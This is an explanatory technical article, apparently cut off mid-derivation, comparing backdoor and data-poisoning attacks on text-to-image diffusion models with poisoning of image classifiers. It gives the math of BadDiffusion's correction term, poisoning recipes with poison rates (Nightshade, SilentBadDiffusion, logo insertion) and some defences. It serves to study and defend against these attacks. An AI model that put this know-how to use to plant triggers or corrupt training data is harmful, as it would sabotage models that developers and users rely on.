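# Backdoor attacks on diffusion models compared with poisoning attacks on classifiers

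## What is a backdoor in a classifier, and how does a diffusion model make an image?

In a backdoor attack, someone trains a hidden behaviour into a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input carries a particular signal, called the trigger, it produces an output the attacker chose in advance, called the target. Early research dealt mostly with image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of several categories. Since 2022, researchers have also planted backdoors in diffusion models, which generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps.

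A classifier learns from labeled pictures, so inserting wrong labels into the training set may be all an attacker needs to do. Altering training examples without changing the training procedure is called data poisoning. A basic diffusion model learns from unlabeled pictures and takes noise as its input, so the attacker has no label to change and no obvious place to put a trigger.

### Poisoning a classifier

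*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) set out the classic form of the classifier attack. In it, a user pays someone else to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and tests it on held-out images before accepting it. The attacker must make the network assign the attacker's label to images with the trigger, while keeping accuracy on ordinary images as high as the user expects. The held-out images contain no triggers, so the user's test cannot expose the backdoor.

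Gu and colleagues copied a random fraction of the training images, stamped a small pattern on each copy and gave it a label they chose. They then added the copies to the training set and trained the network on the enlarged set.

A small invented example shows why this works. Suppose a training set holds 1,000 images of handwritten digits, 100 of each. An attacker copies the 100 sevens, turns the bottom-right pixel of each copy white and labels the copies "1". A network that ignores that pixel now gets every seven twice, with contradictory labels. The best it can do is to give each label a probability of one half, which costs $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ per image under the usual cross-entropy loss, on 200 images. A network that uses the pixel can fit both sets of sevens with a loss near zero. Training lowers the average loss, so it pushes the network towards using the pixel. The poison rate, the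 share of training examples that the attacker altered, is 100 in 1,100, or about 9 per cent. (Gu and colleagues count the copies against the original set, which would make it 10 per cent.)

Their digit experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images, and a network that reached 99.5 per cent accuracy without an attack. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom-right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. Error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09 per cent of triggered images did not receive the attacker's label. In a harder variant, the trigger was meant to raise every digit's label by one, and it worked on more than 99 per cent of triggered images. The attack succeeded when backdoored images made up only 10 per cent of the training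 set. Raising that share made the trigger more reliable but also increased the error on clean images. They also found filters in the network's first layer that responded specifically to the trigger.

They then moved to photographs of American traffic signs, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Three backdoored networks, each with a different sticker design, classified between 90 and 94 per cent of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs was 87 to 90 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the clean network. The trigger also worked outside the dataset. When the researchers put a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. Part of the effect survived retraining. After the researchers simulated a user adapting a backdoored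 network to Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9 per cent on clean images and 61.6 per cent on images with the trigger.

In principle, the attacker only needs a way to get some examples into the training set, because the backdoor comes from the data. Gu and colleagues allowed their attacker more than that, including full control of training, and in some digit experiments they adjusted the step size and batch size so that training would converge.

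The attacker's choice of target, however, is limited to the classifier's finite list of labels, ten for the digits and three for the traffic signs. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoors in diffusion models, contrasts this with generators, where the target can be a replaced object, an altered style or an inserted patch of image.

### Turning an image into noise

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) describes DDPM, the design on which much of the later work builds. Its forward process uses a fixed rule to turn a training image into noise, and its reverse process is learned and turns noise into an image.

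Let $x_0$ be a training image with its pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1. At step $t$ the forward process shrinks the current image slightly and adds a little noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\epsilon_t$$

Here $\epsilon_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise, drawn independently for every pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The numbers $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_T$ make up the noise schedule. The shrinking keeps the spread of pixel values from growing as noise accumulates.

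Nobody has to run these steps one by one. Write $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$. After two steps the image carries the factor $\sqrt{\alpha_1\alpha_2}$, and the two doses of noise, being independent and Gaussian, merge into a single dose with variance $\alpha_2(1-\alpha_1) + (1-\alpha_2) = 1-\alpha_1\alpha_2$. The pattern continues. With $\bar\alpha_t$ for the product $\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_t$, the noisy image at any step is

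$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

The factor $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ gives how much image remains, and $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ how much noise there is.

Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with $\beta$ rising in a straight line from 0.0001 to 0.02. That schedule yields the following values:

| Step $t$ | Image remaining, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ | Noise, $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ |
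|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 750 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.00 |

At step 500, a white pixel, with value 1, contributes 0.28 to the noisy image, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.96. At step 1,000 the pixel contributes 0.006, and the picture is practically gone. Because every training image ends up as practically pure noise, generation can start from pure noise.

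By the same arithmetic, a pattern stamped on a training image shrinks along with the rest of the image, to 0.006 of its strength by the last step. An attacker who stamps training images therefore teaches the model almost nothing about a pattern in the starting noise. To put a trigger there, *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) changed the forward process itself.

### Learning to remove the noise

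The learned part of the model is the denoiser, a neural network written $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$. It takes a noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise in that image. One round of training draws an image from the dataset, a step $t$ at random and a noise pattern $\epsilon$, mixes them by the formula above, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of its prediction. If $x_t$ is the resulting mixture, the loss, averaged over many rounds, is

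$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\,t) - \epsilon\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Ho and colleagues derived this from a bound on the likelihood of the training data, then dropped the weights the derivation gives each step. The simpler loss gave much better pictures. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it lowered the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of image quality where lower is better, from 13.51 to 3.17.

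The correct answer in this loss is $\epsilon$, the noise that the training code has just drawn. It exists only while the training program runs, so someone who controls only the image files cannot change it. In a classifier, the correct answer is a label stored in the dataset, where a poisoner can change it.

A prediction of the noise also implies a guess at the finished picture, written $\hat x_0$. By the mixing formula, subtracting the predicted noise from the noisy image leaves a scaled-down version of that guess:

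$$\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat x_0 = x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ then gives $\hat x_0$ itself. Near step 1,000 this means dividing by 0.006, which magnifies any error in the prediction more than 150 times. Early guesses are therefore poor, so moving towards the picture gradually works better.

### Samplers

The procedure that uses the denoiser's predictions to get from noise to image is the sampler. In DDPM it starts from pure noise $x_T$ and repeats one update for $t = T, \dots, 1$:

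$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - c_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z, \qquad c_t = \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The numerator removes a small fraction $c_t$ of the predicted noise, and $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise, which the sampler leaves out at the last step. At step 500 of the standard schedule, the update subtracts about 1 per cent of the predicted noise, rescales the result by half a per cent and adds new noise with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The sampler adds noise because many slightly cleaner images are compatible with any given noisy one, and the fresh noise determines which of them it produces.

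Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the fresh noise is optional. The training loss depends only on how image and noise mix at each single step, and not on the path between steps. A whole family of samplers can therefore share one trained denoiser. In the notation of Ho and colleagues (Song and colleagues write $\alpha_t$ for what is $\bar\alpha_t$ here), the update is

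$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \sigma_t z$$

One choice of $\sigma_t$ gives the DDPM sampler, in which the same starting noise can lead to very different images. Setting $\sigma_t = 0$ gives DDIM, in which the starting noise alone determines the image.

Samplers can also skip steps. On CIFAR-10, DDIM scored an FID (lower is better) of 4.16 with 100 steps, compared with 4.04 with the full 1,000. With 10 steps, it scored 13.36, while the corresponding sampler that adds fresh noise scored 41.07. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) lists the same training loss for both methods, which differ only in sampling. Whoever runs a model can therefore choose the sampler after training, and an attacker who trained the model may not know which one will be used.

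### How a prompt steers the image

In the model described so far, the image depends only on the noise. In a text-to-image model, the denoiser also receives the prompt. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the architecture behind Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model. This architecture compresses each image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and adds and removes noise there. With eightfold compression along each side, a 512-by-512 picture becomes a 64-by-64 grid. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors. At several layers of the denoiser, cross-attention compares each position in the latent with these vectors and mixes them in, giving more weight to better matches, so the words influence the predicted noise at every step. The training loss is still the squared error, but the denoiser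 now has the prompt as an extra input. After the last denoising step, a decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass. Many systems strengthen the prompt's effect with a technique introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022). During training, the condition (here, the prompt) is sometimes blanked out so that the denoiser also learns to work without it. The sampler then computes both predictions and uses $(1+w)$ times the one with the prompt minus $w$ times the one without. For example, if the prediction for some value is 0.5 with the prompt and 0.3 without it, and $w$ is 2, the sampler uses 0.9.

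Captions bring back something like labels. A text-to-image model learns from pairs of picture and text, and a poisoner can mismatch such pairs.

### Measuring a backdoor

Researchers judge a backdoored model by its utility, which is how well it works on inputs without the trigger, and its specificity, which is how reliably and exactly the trigger produces the target. Both are easy to measure for a classifier. Utility is measured by accuracy on ordinary images, and specificity by the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs classified as the target. Researchers need other measures for diffusion models because an image generated from noise has no correct answer to compare it with.

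For utility the usual choice is FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proposed for an earlier family of image generators. A pre-trained network called Inception converts every real and every generated image into a vector of features. FID treats each collection of vectors as a Gaussian cloud, with means $m_r, m_g$ and covariances $C_r, C_g$, and computes the distance between the clouds:

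$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m_r - m_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C_r + C_g - 2\,(C_r C_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging images in controlled ways, including blur, noise, black rectangles and swirls, and found that it rose steadily with the damage. The score also depends on the reference images. The DDPM model that scored 3.17 against the CIFAR-10 training set scored 5.24 against the test set, so a backdoored model's FID means little without the clean model's FID, computed the same way. Because FID compares whole collections of images, a low score on clean samples does not measure what the model does when a trigger appears.

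When the target is one fixed picture, specificity can be measured directly by the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared pixel difference between the output and that picture. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.01 means a typical error of a tenth of the full range. Chou and colleagues average the MSE over 10,000 samples of starting noise that contain the trigger.

MSE doesn't work when the target is "a cat" in place of "a dog", because many different pictures would count as a success. Researchers then use the attack success rate, which requires a person or a model to judge whether each picture shows the target. For one attack meant to turn dogs into cats, Lin and colleagues report a success rate of 37.1 per cent when judged by an image classifier and 61.1 per cent when judged by GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images. Success rates from papers that use different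 judges are therefore hard to compare.

Comparing poison rates, the fraction of training samples an attacker modifies, also requires care. In the classifier attack, modifying those samples is nearly all the attacker does. Chou and colleagues also report a poison rate, but their attacker changes the training loss as well. At a rate of 10 per cent in both settings, the same share of the data would be altered, but the diffusion attacker would have much more control over the training.

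## What happens if only the training data are poisoned, as with a classifier?

Someone who can alter only the training examples cannot plant a trigger in a diffusion model's starting noise, because generation begins from the last step of the forward process, and by then almost nothing stamped on a training image remains. Poisoned data can still make a text-to-image model produce the wrong picture for an ordinary prompt, and in at least one attack they create a true backdoor, with a prompt as the trigger.

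### Why a stamped pattern cannot become a noise trigger

A pattern $g$ stamped on a training image keeps only 0.6 per cent of its strength at step 1,000 of the standard schedule, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Making the pattern bigger hardly helps. Even if it shifted all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) by 1, the best possible detector would get a signal only about a third as large as the noise in its reading.

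To trigger the backdoor, the attacker would add the pattern to the starting noise at full strength, giving $x_T = \epsilon + g$. But training has not linked such an input to a target. The denoiser's training inputs at step 1,000 are almost pure noise, so a well-trained network predicts nearly the whole input as noise and will tend to treat the pattern as noise too. Filling the training set with copies of a target image wouldn't help either. The model might occasionally produce that image from ordinary noise, but the attacker couldn't make it do so on demand.

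Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, make a broader statement, that "traditional data poisoning does not work with diffusion models". Their reason is that these models learn the score function of the data distribution and not the distribution itself. The score function is the gradient of the log-probability. At any noisy image, it points in the direction in which images become more probable fastest. A trained denoiser estimates it up to a factor:

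$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) \approx -\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log q(x_t)$$

Here $q(x_t)$ is the distribution of noisy images at step $t$. This reason alone does not support such a broad conclusion, because changing the training data changes the score. A model trained on pictures with a stamped corner will generate pictures with a stamped corner. But a poisoner cannot change the score at the last step, where $q(x_T)$ is practically the same Gaussian distribution whatever the training images were. The statement therefore holds for the attack that Chou and colleagues study first, in which a pattern in the starting noise makes the model generate a target image, but not for models that take a prompt. The forward process adds no noise to captions, so they reach the denoiser intact at every step, and a poisoner can rewrite them.

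### Stamped pictures with the wrong caption

In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) attacked diffusion models that take a class name or a prompt. They poisoned the training set, as in an attack on a classifier, and did not change the loss or the sampler. They trained a DDPM on CIFAR-10 from scratch and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on two small sets of photographs, ImageNette, with ten classes, and Caltech15, with fifteen classes of 200 pictures each. Every caption in the Stable Diffusion experiments had the form "A photo of a [class name]".

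In each dataset they picked one target class, which for ImageNette was "garbage truck". They then took pictures from the other classes, stamped a pattern on them and gave them the target class's caption. A stamped picture of a church, for example, was captioned "A photo of a garbage truck". One pattern was a black-and-white square a tenth the size of the image, and the other was a Hello Kitty picture laid faintly over the whole image. They added no pattern to the genuine pictures of garbage trucks.

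After training at a poison rate of 10 per cent, they asked the model for 1,000 garbage trucks. One classifier judged what each picture showed, and another checked for the pattern. With the square, the results were as follows:

| | Garbage truck | Something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Pattern present** | 19.4% | 54.0% |
| **Pattern absent** | 26.1% | 0.5% |

Only about a quarter of the pictures were what a user would have wanted. Image quality for other prompts was nearly the same as for a model trained on clean data, with an FID on ImageNette of 22.88 compared with 22.91.

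This attack isn't a backdoor in the strict sense, because nobody supplies a trigger during generation. The user types an ordinary prompt, and the poisoned model includes the pattern in its output. Pan and colleagues still call the pattern a trigger because it acts as one in a classifier. The attacker can't choose which users get the bad pictures, and anyone who tests the model on "garbage truck" will notice the problem.

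#### Trigger amplification

The pattern appeared in 73.4 per cent of the generated pictures, which looks enormous next to a poison rate of 10 per cent. But all the poisoned pictures share one caption, so the fair comparison is with the pattern's share among training images that have that caption. If $p$ is the poison rate among images outside the target class, $N_{nt}$ the number of those images and $N_t$ the number of genuine target images, the share is

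$$p_t = \frac{p\,N_{nt}}{p\,N_{nt} + N_t}$$

With ten classes of equal size and $p = 0.1$, this gives $0.9/1.9$, or 47 per cent. Pan and colleagues' main text defines the poison rate as a share of the whole training set, which would make it 50 per cent. So the model exaggerated the pattern by a factor of about 1.5, and not by a factor of seven. The same calculation for their other published figures gives:

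| Dataset | Poison rate | Pattern among training images with the target caption | Pattern among generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 5% | 31–33% | 50.2% |
| ImageNette | 10% | 47–50% | 73.4% |
| Caltech15 | 5% | 41–43% | 90.4% |
| Caltech15 | 10% | 58–60% | 94.0% |

Pan and colleagues call this surplus trigger amplification. On ImageNette at 10 per cent, most of the surplus consists of garbage trucks with the pattern, a combination that occurs nowhere in the training set. Wrong pictures with the pattern made up 54 per cent of the output, only a little more than their share of the training data. The denoiser has evidently linked the caption to trucks and to the pattern separately, and can draw both at once.

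Further experiments fit this reading. When Pan and colleagues changed captions without stamping the pictures, the model produced wrong pictures but no pattern. When they stamped pictures but kept the correct captions, a "clean-label" attack, the model produced no wrong pictures, but the pattern was still more common in the output than in the training data. Stronger classifier-free guidance increased the amplification, possibly because guidance pushes a picture towards whatever sets its prompt apart from others, and the square occurs under no other caption. On CIFAR-10, a sampler with more randomness produced fewer wrong pictures with the pattern. Stamping pictures that appeared more than once in the training set made the effect slightly stronger and made the model more likely to copy training images.

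The kind of damage changes with the poison rate. At 1 per cent, most pictures with the pattern still showed the right object, but from around 5 per cent, most showed a wrong one. Pan and colleagues describe this as a phase transition, though the change looks more gradual in the published numbers. When the poison rate rose from 5 to 10 per cent on Caltech15, the share of generated pictures with the pattern and the right object fell from 37.6 to 24.4 per cent, while the share with the pattern and a wrong object rose from 52.8 to 69.6 per cent. On ImageNette, both shares grew.

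#### A weaker result with richer captions

Lin and colleagues reran the attack for their benchmark, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and more varied text descriptions. The patch appeared in 34.1 per cent of the pictures that should have had it. The preservation rate, which measures how much of the rest of the prompt a picture still shows, was 25.7 per cent, and the FID was 105. On the same three measures, an attack that puts a trigger in the caption and also changes the training loss scored 99.6 per cent, 89.7 per cent and 21. It needed 500 poisoned examples, compared with the 850 used in the data-only attack.

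Lin and colleagues suggest that the recipe depends on the simple caption template and small classification datasets of the original experiments. This is plausible because a fixed template gives every poisoned picture the same caption. But their rerun doesn't isolate the cause. The poisoned model got 19.5 per cent of the details in ordinary prompts right, compared with 84.5 per cent for the other attack, so training had damaged the model in general. In Pan and colleagues' own comparison, on 500 pictures of cats and dogs, the data-only attack came much closer to the attack with the altered loss. At a 50 per cent poison rate, wrong pictures with the patch made up 53.2 per cent of the output, compared with 58.4 per cent.

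### Using a poisoned generator to clean up a dataset

Pan and colleagues also used the poisoned diffusion model to make safer training data for a classifier. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, once on the poisoned ImageNette and once on an equal number of pictures generated by the diffusion model trained on it. At a poison rate of 1 per cent, with the square as the trigger, using the generated pictures cut the attack success rate from 87.1 to 0.65 per cent. At this rate, most generated pictures with the square show the right object, so few of the classifier's training pictures combine the square with a wrong label. Using the generated pictures also lowered ordinary accuracy from 99.4 to 96.9 per cent.

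The protection weakens as the poison rate rises and wrong pictures become more common. With the square, the attack's success rate after cleaning was 14.5 per cent at 2 per cent poisoning and 55.6 per cent at 5 per cent, so a defender who doesn't know the poison rate can't rely on this method alone. Results also varied with the dataset and the pattern. On Caltech15 with the faint Hello Kitty, cleaning at 1 per cent poisoning only reduced the success rate from 83.0 to 47.7 per cent, and accuracy fell by about nine percentage points.

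Amplification can also help expose poisoning. Pan and colleagues ran three existing detectors of poisoned images on the training sets and on generated images. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a poisoned image as more suspicious than a clean one (0.5 is guessing). All three scored higher on the generated images in every setting, but the gains varied widely. One detector's score rose from 0.56 to 0.77 for the faint Hello Kitty on ImageNette at 5 per cent poisoning, while the gain in another setting was 0.001.

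A diffusion model can also serve as the classifier. One adds noise to a picture, has the denoiser predict that noise under each class name, and picks the name that gives the smallest error. On CIFAR-10 at 1 per cent poisoning, the trigger fooled such a classifier 62.4 per cent of the time, compared with 99.4 per cent for an ordinary one. For a stamped picture, the errors under the correct class name are largest around the stamp. When Pan and colleagues discarded the largest tenth of the errors, the trigger's success rate dropped to 13.6 per cent, and accuracy fell from 95.6 to 92.3 per cent. At 10 per cent poisoning, the trigger still worked 45.7 per cent of the time.

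### Corrupting a single concept

The formula for $p_t$ also suggests why a very large training set gives less protection than its size implies. If a model is trained on a billion pictures, for example, and 1,000 of them have captions that mention a certain breed of dog, an attacker who adds 500 pictures mislabeled as that breed alters only 0.00005 per cent of the dataset but supplies a third of the pictures from which the model learns about the breed.

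Shan, Ding and colleagues' *Nightshade* (2023) exploits this sparsity. Researchers had generally expected poisoning to require close to 20 per cent of the training set, but this attack could corrupt a concept with 500 to 1,000 simply mislabeled pictures, or about 100 optimised ones. An optimised picture still looks like a dog to a person and has a correct caption, but small changes to its pixels make the model's image encoder represent it much like a cat. After training on enough of these pictures, the model generates a cat when asked for a dog. Someone checking pictures against captions cannot see the mismatch, which is a clear advantage over the stamped churches in Pan and colleagues' experiments.

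Nightshade has no trigger either. Everyone who asks for the poisoned concept gets the wrong picture, and the damage spreads to related prompts, which makes the attack harder to hide. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used poisoning to make harmless prompts such as "a photo of a cat" produce unsafe images. The poisoning also affected prompts they had not targeted, and they identified similarity between concepts as an important cause.

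When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts in the same model, it broke down altogether. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) offers an explanation based on cross-attention, the mechanism that ties words to parts of the picture. Each poisoned concept makes it harder to match words consistently with visual features. With enough poisoned concepts, the model produces incoherent images even for unpoisoned prompts.

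### Hiding a picture in pieces

Poisoning only the training data can also produce a real backdoor. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes one such attack, SilentBadDiffusion, which aims to make a model reproduce a particular copyrighted image. The attacker owns the copyright and wants grounds to sue the company that trained the model. Because the company has kept the image out of its training data, the attacker must poison the data without supplying the image itself.

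The attack splits the image into its main visual elements, between four and five on average, and writes a phrase describing each. It then places each element in new scenery and adds many different pictures to the training set, each with one element of the original and a matching caption. None resembles the original closely enough for a copy-detection program to flag it. The trigger is a prompt containing all the phrases, which makes the model combine the elements it has learned. The model still produces normal pictures from ordinary prompts, with FID scores close to those of a model trained on clean data.

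Wang and colleagues counted a generated picture as infringing if the copy-detection program scored its similarity to the original above 0.5, which is a research convention and not a legal test. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 10 per cent poison rate and targets from a set of Pokémon pictures, 33 per cent of the pictures made with the trigger prompt met this standard. For targets from a collection of Midjourney images, the figure was 48 per cent. They then kept the number of poisoned pictures at about 118 per target and added more and more clean ones:

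| Clean images | Poison rate | Infringing pictures from the trigger prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.3% | 25.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 15.7% |
| 30,000 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| 60,000 | 0.2% | 1.1% |

The paper's main result, that the attack works at a poison rate of 0.20 per cent, therefore means that about one attempt in a hundred succeeds. That may be enough for a lawsuit, since the attacker can keep trying and needs only a few good copies, but it is very weak for an attacker who wants reliable control over the output. In a separate test with 10,000 clean images, the attack produced no infringing images when the number of poisoned images was cut to six.

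The title's claim about stronger models is based on results from five successive versions of Stable Diffusion. On the Pokémon targets, the infringement rate rose from 8.6 per cent for version 1.1 to 32.9 per cent for version 1.4, then fell to 31.4 per cent for version 1.5. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to the later versions' better ability to combine several elements in one picture, which the attack requires. These are early models from one family, so the trend may not extend to later designs.

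The attacker also has less choice of trigger here than with a classifier. Gu and colleagues could make a single bright pixel trigger any label, but SilentBadDiffusion's trigger has to describe the target element by element, because the model uses ordinary associations between words and things to turn a prompt into a picture.

### Later data-only attacks

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, used no trigger and left the captions unchanged. They blended brand logos into training pictures so that the logos looked like natural parts of objects, then fine-tuned SDXL, a larger successor to the early Stable Diffusion models, on the result. The model then produced objects bearing the logo even when the prompt didn't mention it, though much less often than the logo appeared in the training data. With a training set of Midjourney pictures, the logo appeared in 10.5 per cent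 of the output when 25 per cent of the set was poisoned, and in 45 per cent when all of it was.

This is the opposite of trigger amplification, probably because nothing in the captions tied the logo to particular words. When Jang and colleagues put the logo only on pictures of backpacks and asked for backpacks, it appeared in 48.5 per cent of outputs at a poison rate of 5 per cent, and in 78.5 per cent at a rate of 25 per cent. The untargeted version also worked on FLUX, a model with a different architecture, but less often. Logos appeared in 23.9 per cent of its outputs when every training picture carried one. Models trained on the poisoned model's output also reproduced the logo, so it can spread to people who never used the original dataset. Checking pictures one at a time mostly failed to reveal the logos, but GPT-4o could find them when it was given several pictures together and the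 repetition was visible.

Most of these attacks need the attacker's captions to still be attached to the pictures during training, but developers increasingly have a vision-language model write new captions for the pictures they collect. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, showed that an attacker can exploit this step by altering pictures so that the captioning model describes them wrongly. The developer's own software then creates the mismatched pairs. The attack succeeded more than 73 per cent of the time against commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft, whose inner workings the researchers could not see. Defences helped, but an attacker who knew about them could get around them. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes an attack at a later stage, which poisons the preference data developers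 use to adjust a finished model to human preferences.

Data poisoning can plant a visual trigger if the model takes a picture as input. ControlNet is an add-on network that steers a diffusion model with a guiding image, such as a sketch or a pose. In *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025), the attacker controls only a small part of ControlNet's training data and has no access to the training process or the model. Each poisoned example pairs a guiding image that contains a trigger with a target picture. Like a caption, the guiding image reaches the network without added noise. The trigger therefore keeps its full strength at every denoising step, and the attack works much as it did on classifiers in 2017.

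## How is a trigger built into the diffusion process itself?

Stamping a trigger on training pictures leaves practically no trace of it in the starting noise. An attacker who wants the trigger there must change the training procedure, so that the denoiser is trained on noisy inputs that contain the trigger and learns how to respond. BadDiffusion (Chou and colleagues, 2022) does this by adding a second forward process. In *TEMPO-Diffusion*, Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) call BadDiffusion foundational and still train their own attack with its loss.

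The BadDiffusion attacker trains or fine-tunes a model and publishes it. A user downloads the model, measures its FID and accepts it if the score is as good as advertised, much as in the classifier scenario of Gu and colleagues.

### A second forward process

The attacker picks a share of the training pictures, the poison rate, and stamps the trigger on each of them. Stamping replaces the pixels under the trigger and leaves the rest of the picture alone. If $x$ is the picture, $g$ the trigger and $M$ a mask with the value 1 under the trigger and 0 elsewhere, the stamped picture is

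$$r = M \odot g + (1-M)\odot x$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Up to this point the procedure matches the classifier attack, in which the attacker would now add a false label. In BadDiffusion, the attacker pairs the stamped picture with a target picture $y$ and mixes both with noise:

$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;y + (1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\;r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

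Without the term in $r$, this would be the ordinary forward process applied to the target. The term adds the stamped picture with a weight that grows as the target's weight shrinks, and the two weights always add up to 1. By the last step the target is practically gone, leaving the stamped picture at almost full strength with the full amount of noise added.

(A restatement later in the paper gives $r$ the coefficient $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, which at step 500 would be 0.96 instead of 0.72. This looks like a slip, because the paper's own reverse step follows from the version above.)

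### The correction term

To work out what the denoiser has to predict, subtract $r$ from both sides:

$$x'_t - r = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(y - r) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

This is the ordinary forward process again, with $y-r$ in the place of the training picture. The attacker has only moved the origin, so that the process ends in noise centred on $r$ and not on zero. The ordinary reverse step therefore applies to the shifted image. With the true noise $\epsilon$ in place of a prediction, the DDPM update is

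$$x'_{t-1} - r = \frac{x'_t - r - c_t\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z$$

Moving $r$ to the right-hand side gives

$$x'_{t-1} = \frac{x'_t - c_t\,\epsilon - (1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\,r}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z$$

The fresh noise $\sigma_t z$ is the same as before, since a shift doesn't change how widely values spread. Each step is the ordinary update, except that it must also subtract a little of $r$.

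The user's sampler has no such term. It subtracts $c_t$ times whatever the denoiser predicts, and the attacker doesn't control the user's sampling code. The denoiser's output must therefore include the part that removes $r$. Setting $c_t\,\epsilon_\theta$ equal to $c_t\,\epsilon + (1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\,r$ and dividing by $c_t$ gives

$$\epsilon_\theta = \epsilon + \lambda_t\,r, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{1-\sqrt{\alpha_t}}{c_t} = \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

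The second form of $\lambda_t$ follows because $\beta_t$, the numerator of $c_t$, equals $(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})(1+\sqrt{\alpha_t})$. The quantity $\lambda_t r$ is the correction term. Since $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ is always close to 1, $\lambda_t$ is about half the noise level. Chou, Chen and Ho, in *BadDiffusion*, the slides for their conference presentation, sum up the whole attack as adding a correction term to the diffusion process. (In the later VillanDiffusion framework, the same phrase means the coefficient of the trigger in the forward process.)

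On the standard schedule of 1,000 steps, the formulas give these values:

| Step $t$ | Share of target $y$ | Share of stamped picture $r$ | Noise | Correction $\lambda_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 750 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.994 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, derived the same coefficient differently, by equating the amount of trigger the forward process adds at each step with the amount the sampler has to remove. They also measured how much of the trigger appears in the outputs of backdoored denoisers. The curve hardly varied across triggers and targets, as expected from the formula, since $\lambda_t$ depends on neither.

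The training loss now has two cases. Clean pictures keep the ordinary loss, in which the correct answer is $\epsilon$ alone. For a backdoored example the loss is

$$\lVert \epsilon + \lambda_t r - \epsilon_\theta(x'_t,\;t)\rVert^2$$

The training target $\epsilon + \lambda_t r$ corresponds to the false label in the classifier attack. Because this target contains freshly drawn noise, only someone who controls the training code can supply it.

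### One pixel at step 500

At step 500, a pixel in a backdoored example has the value

$$x'_{500} = 0.28\,y + 0.72\,r + 0.96\,\epsilon$$

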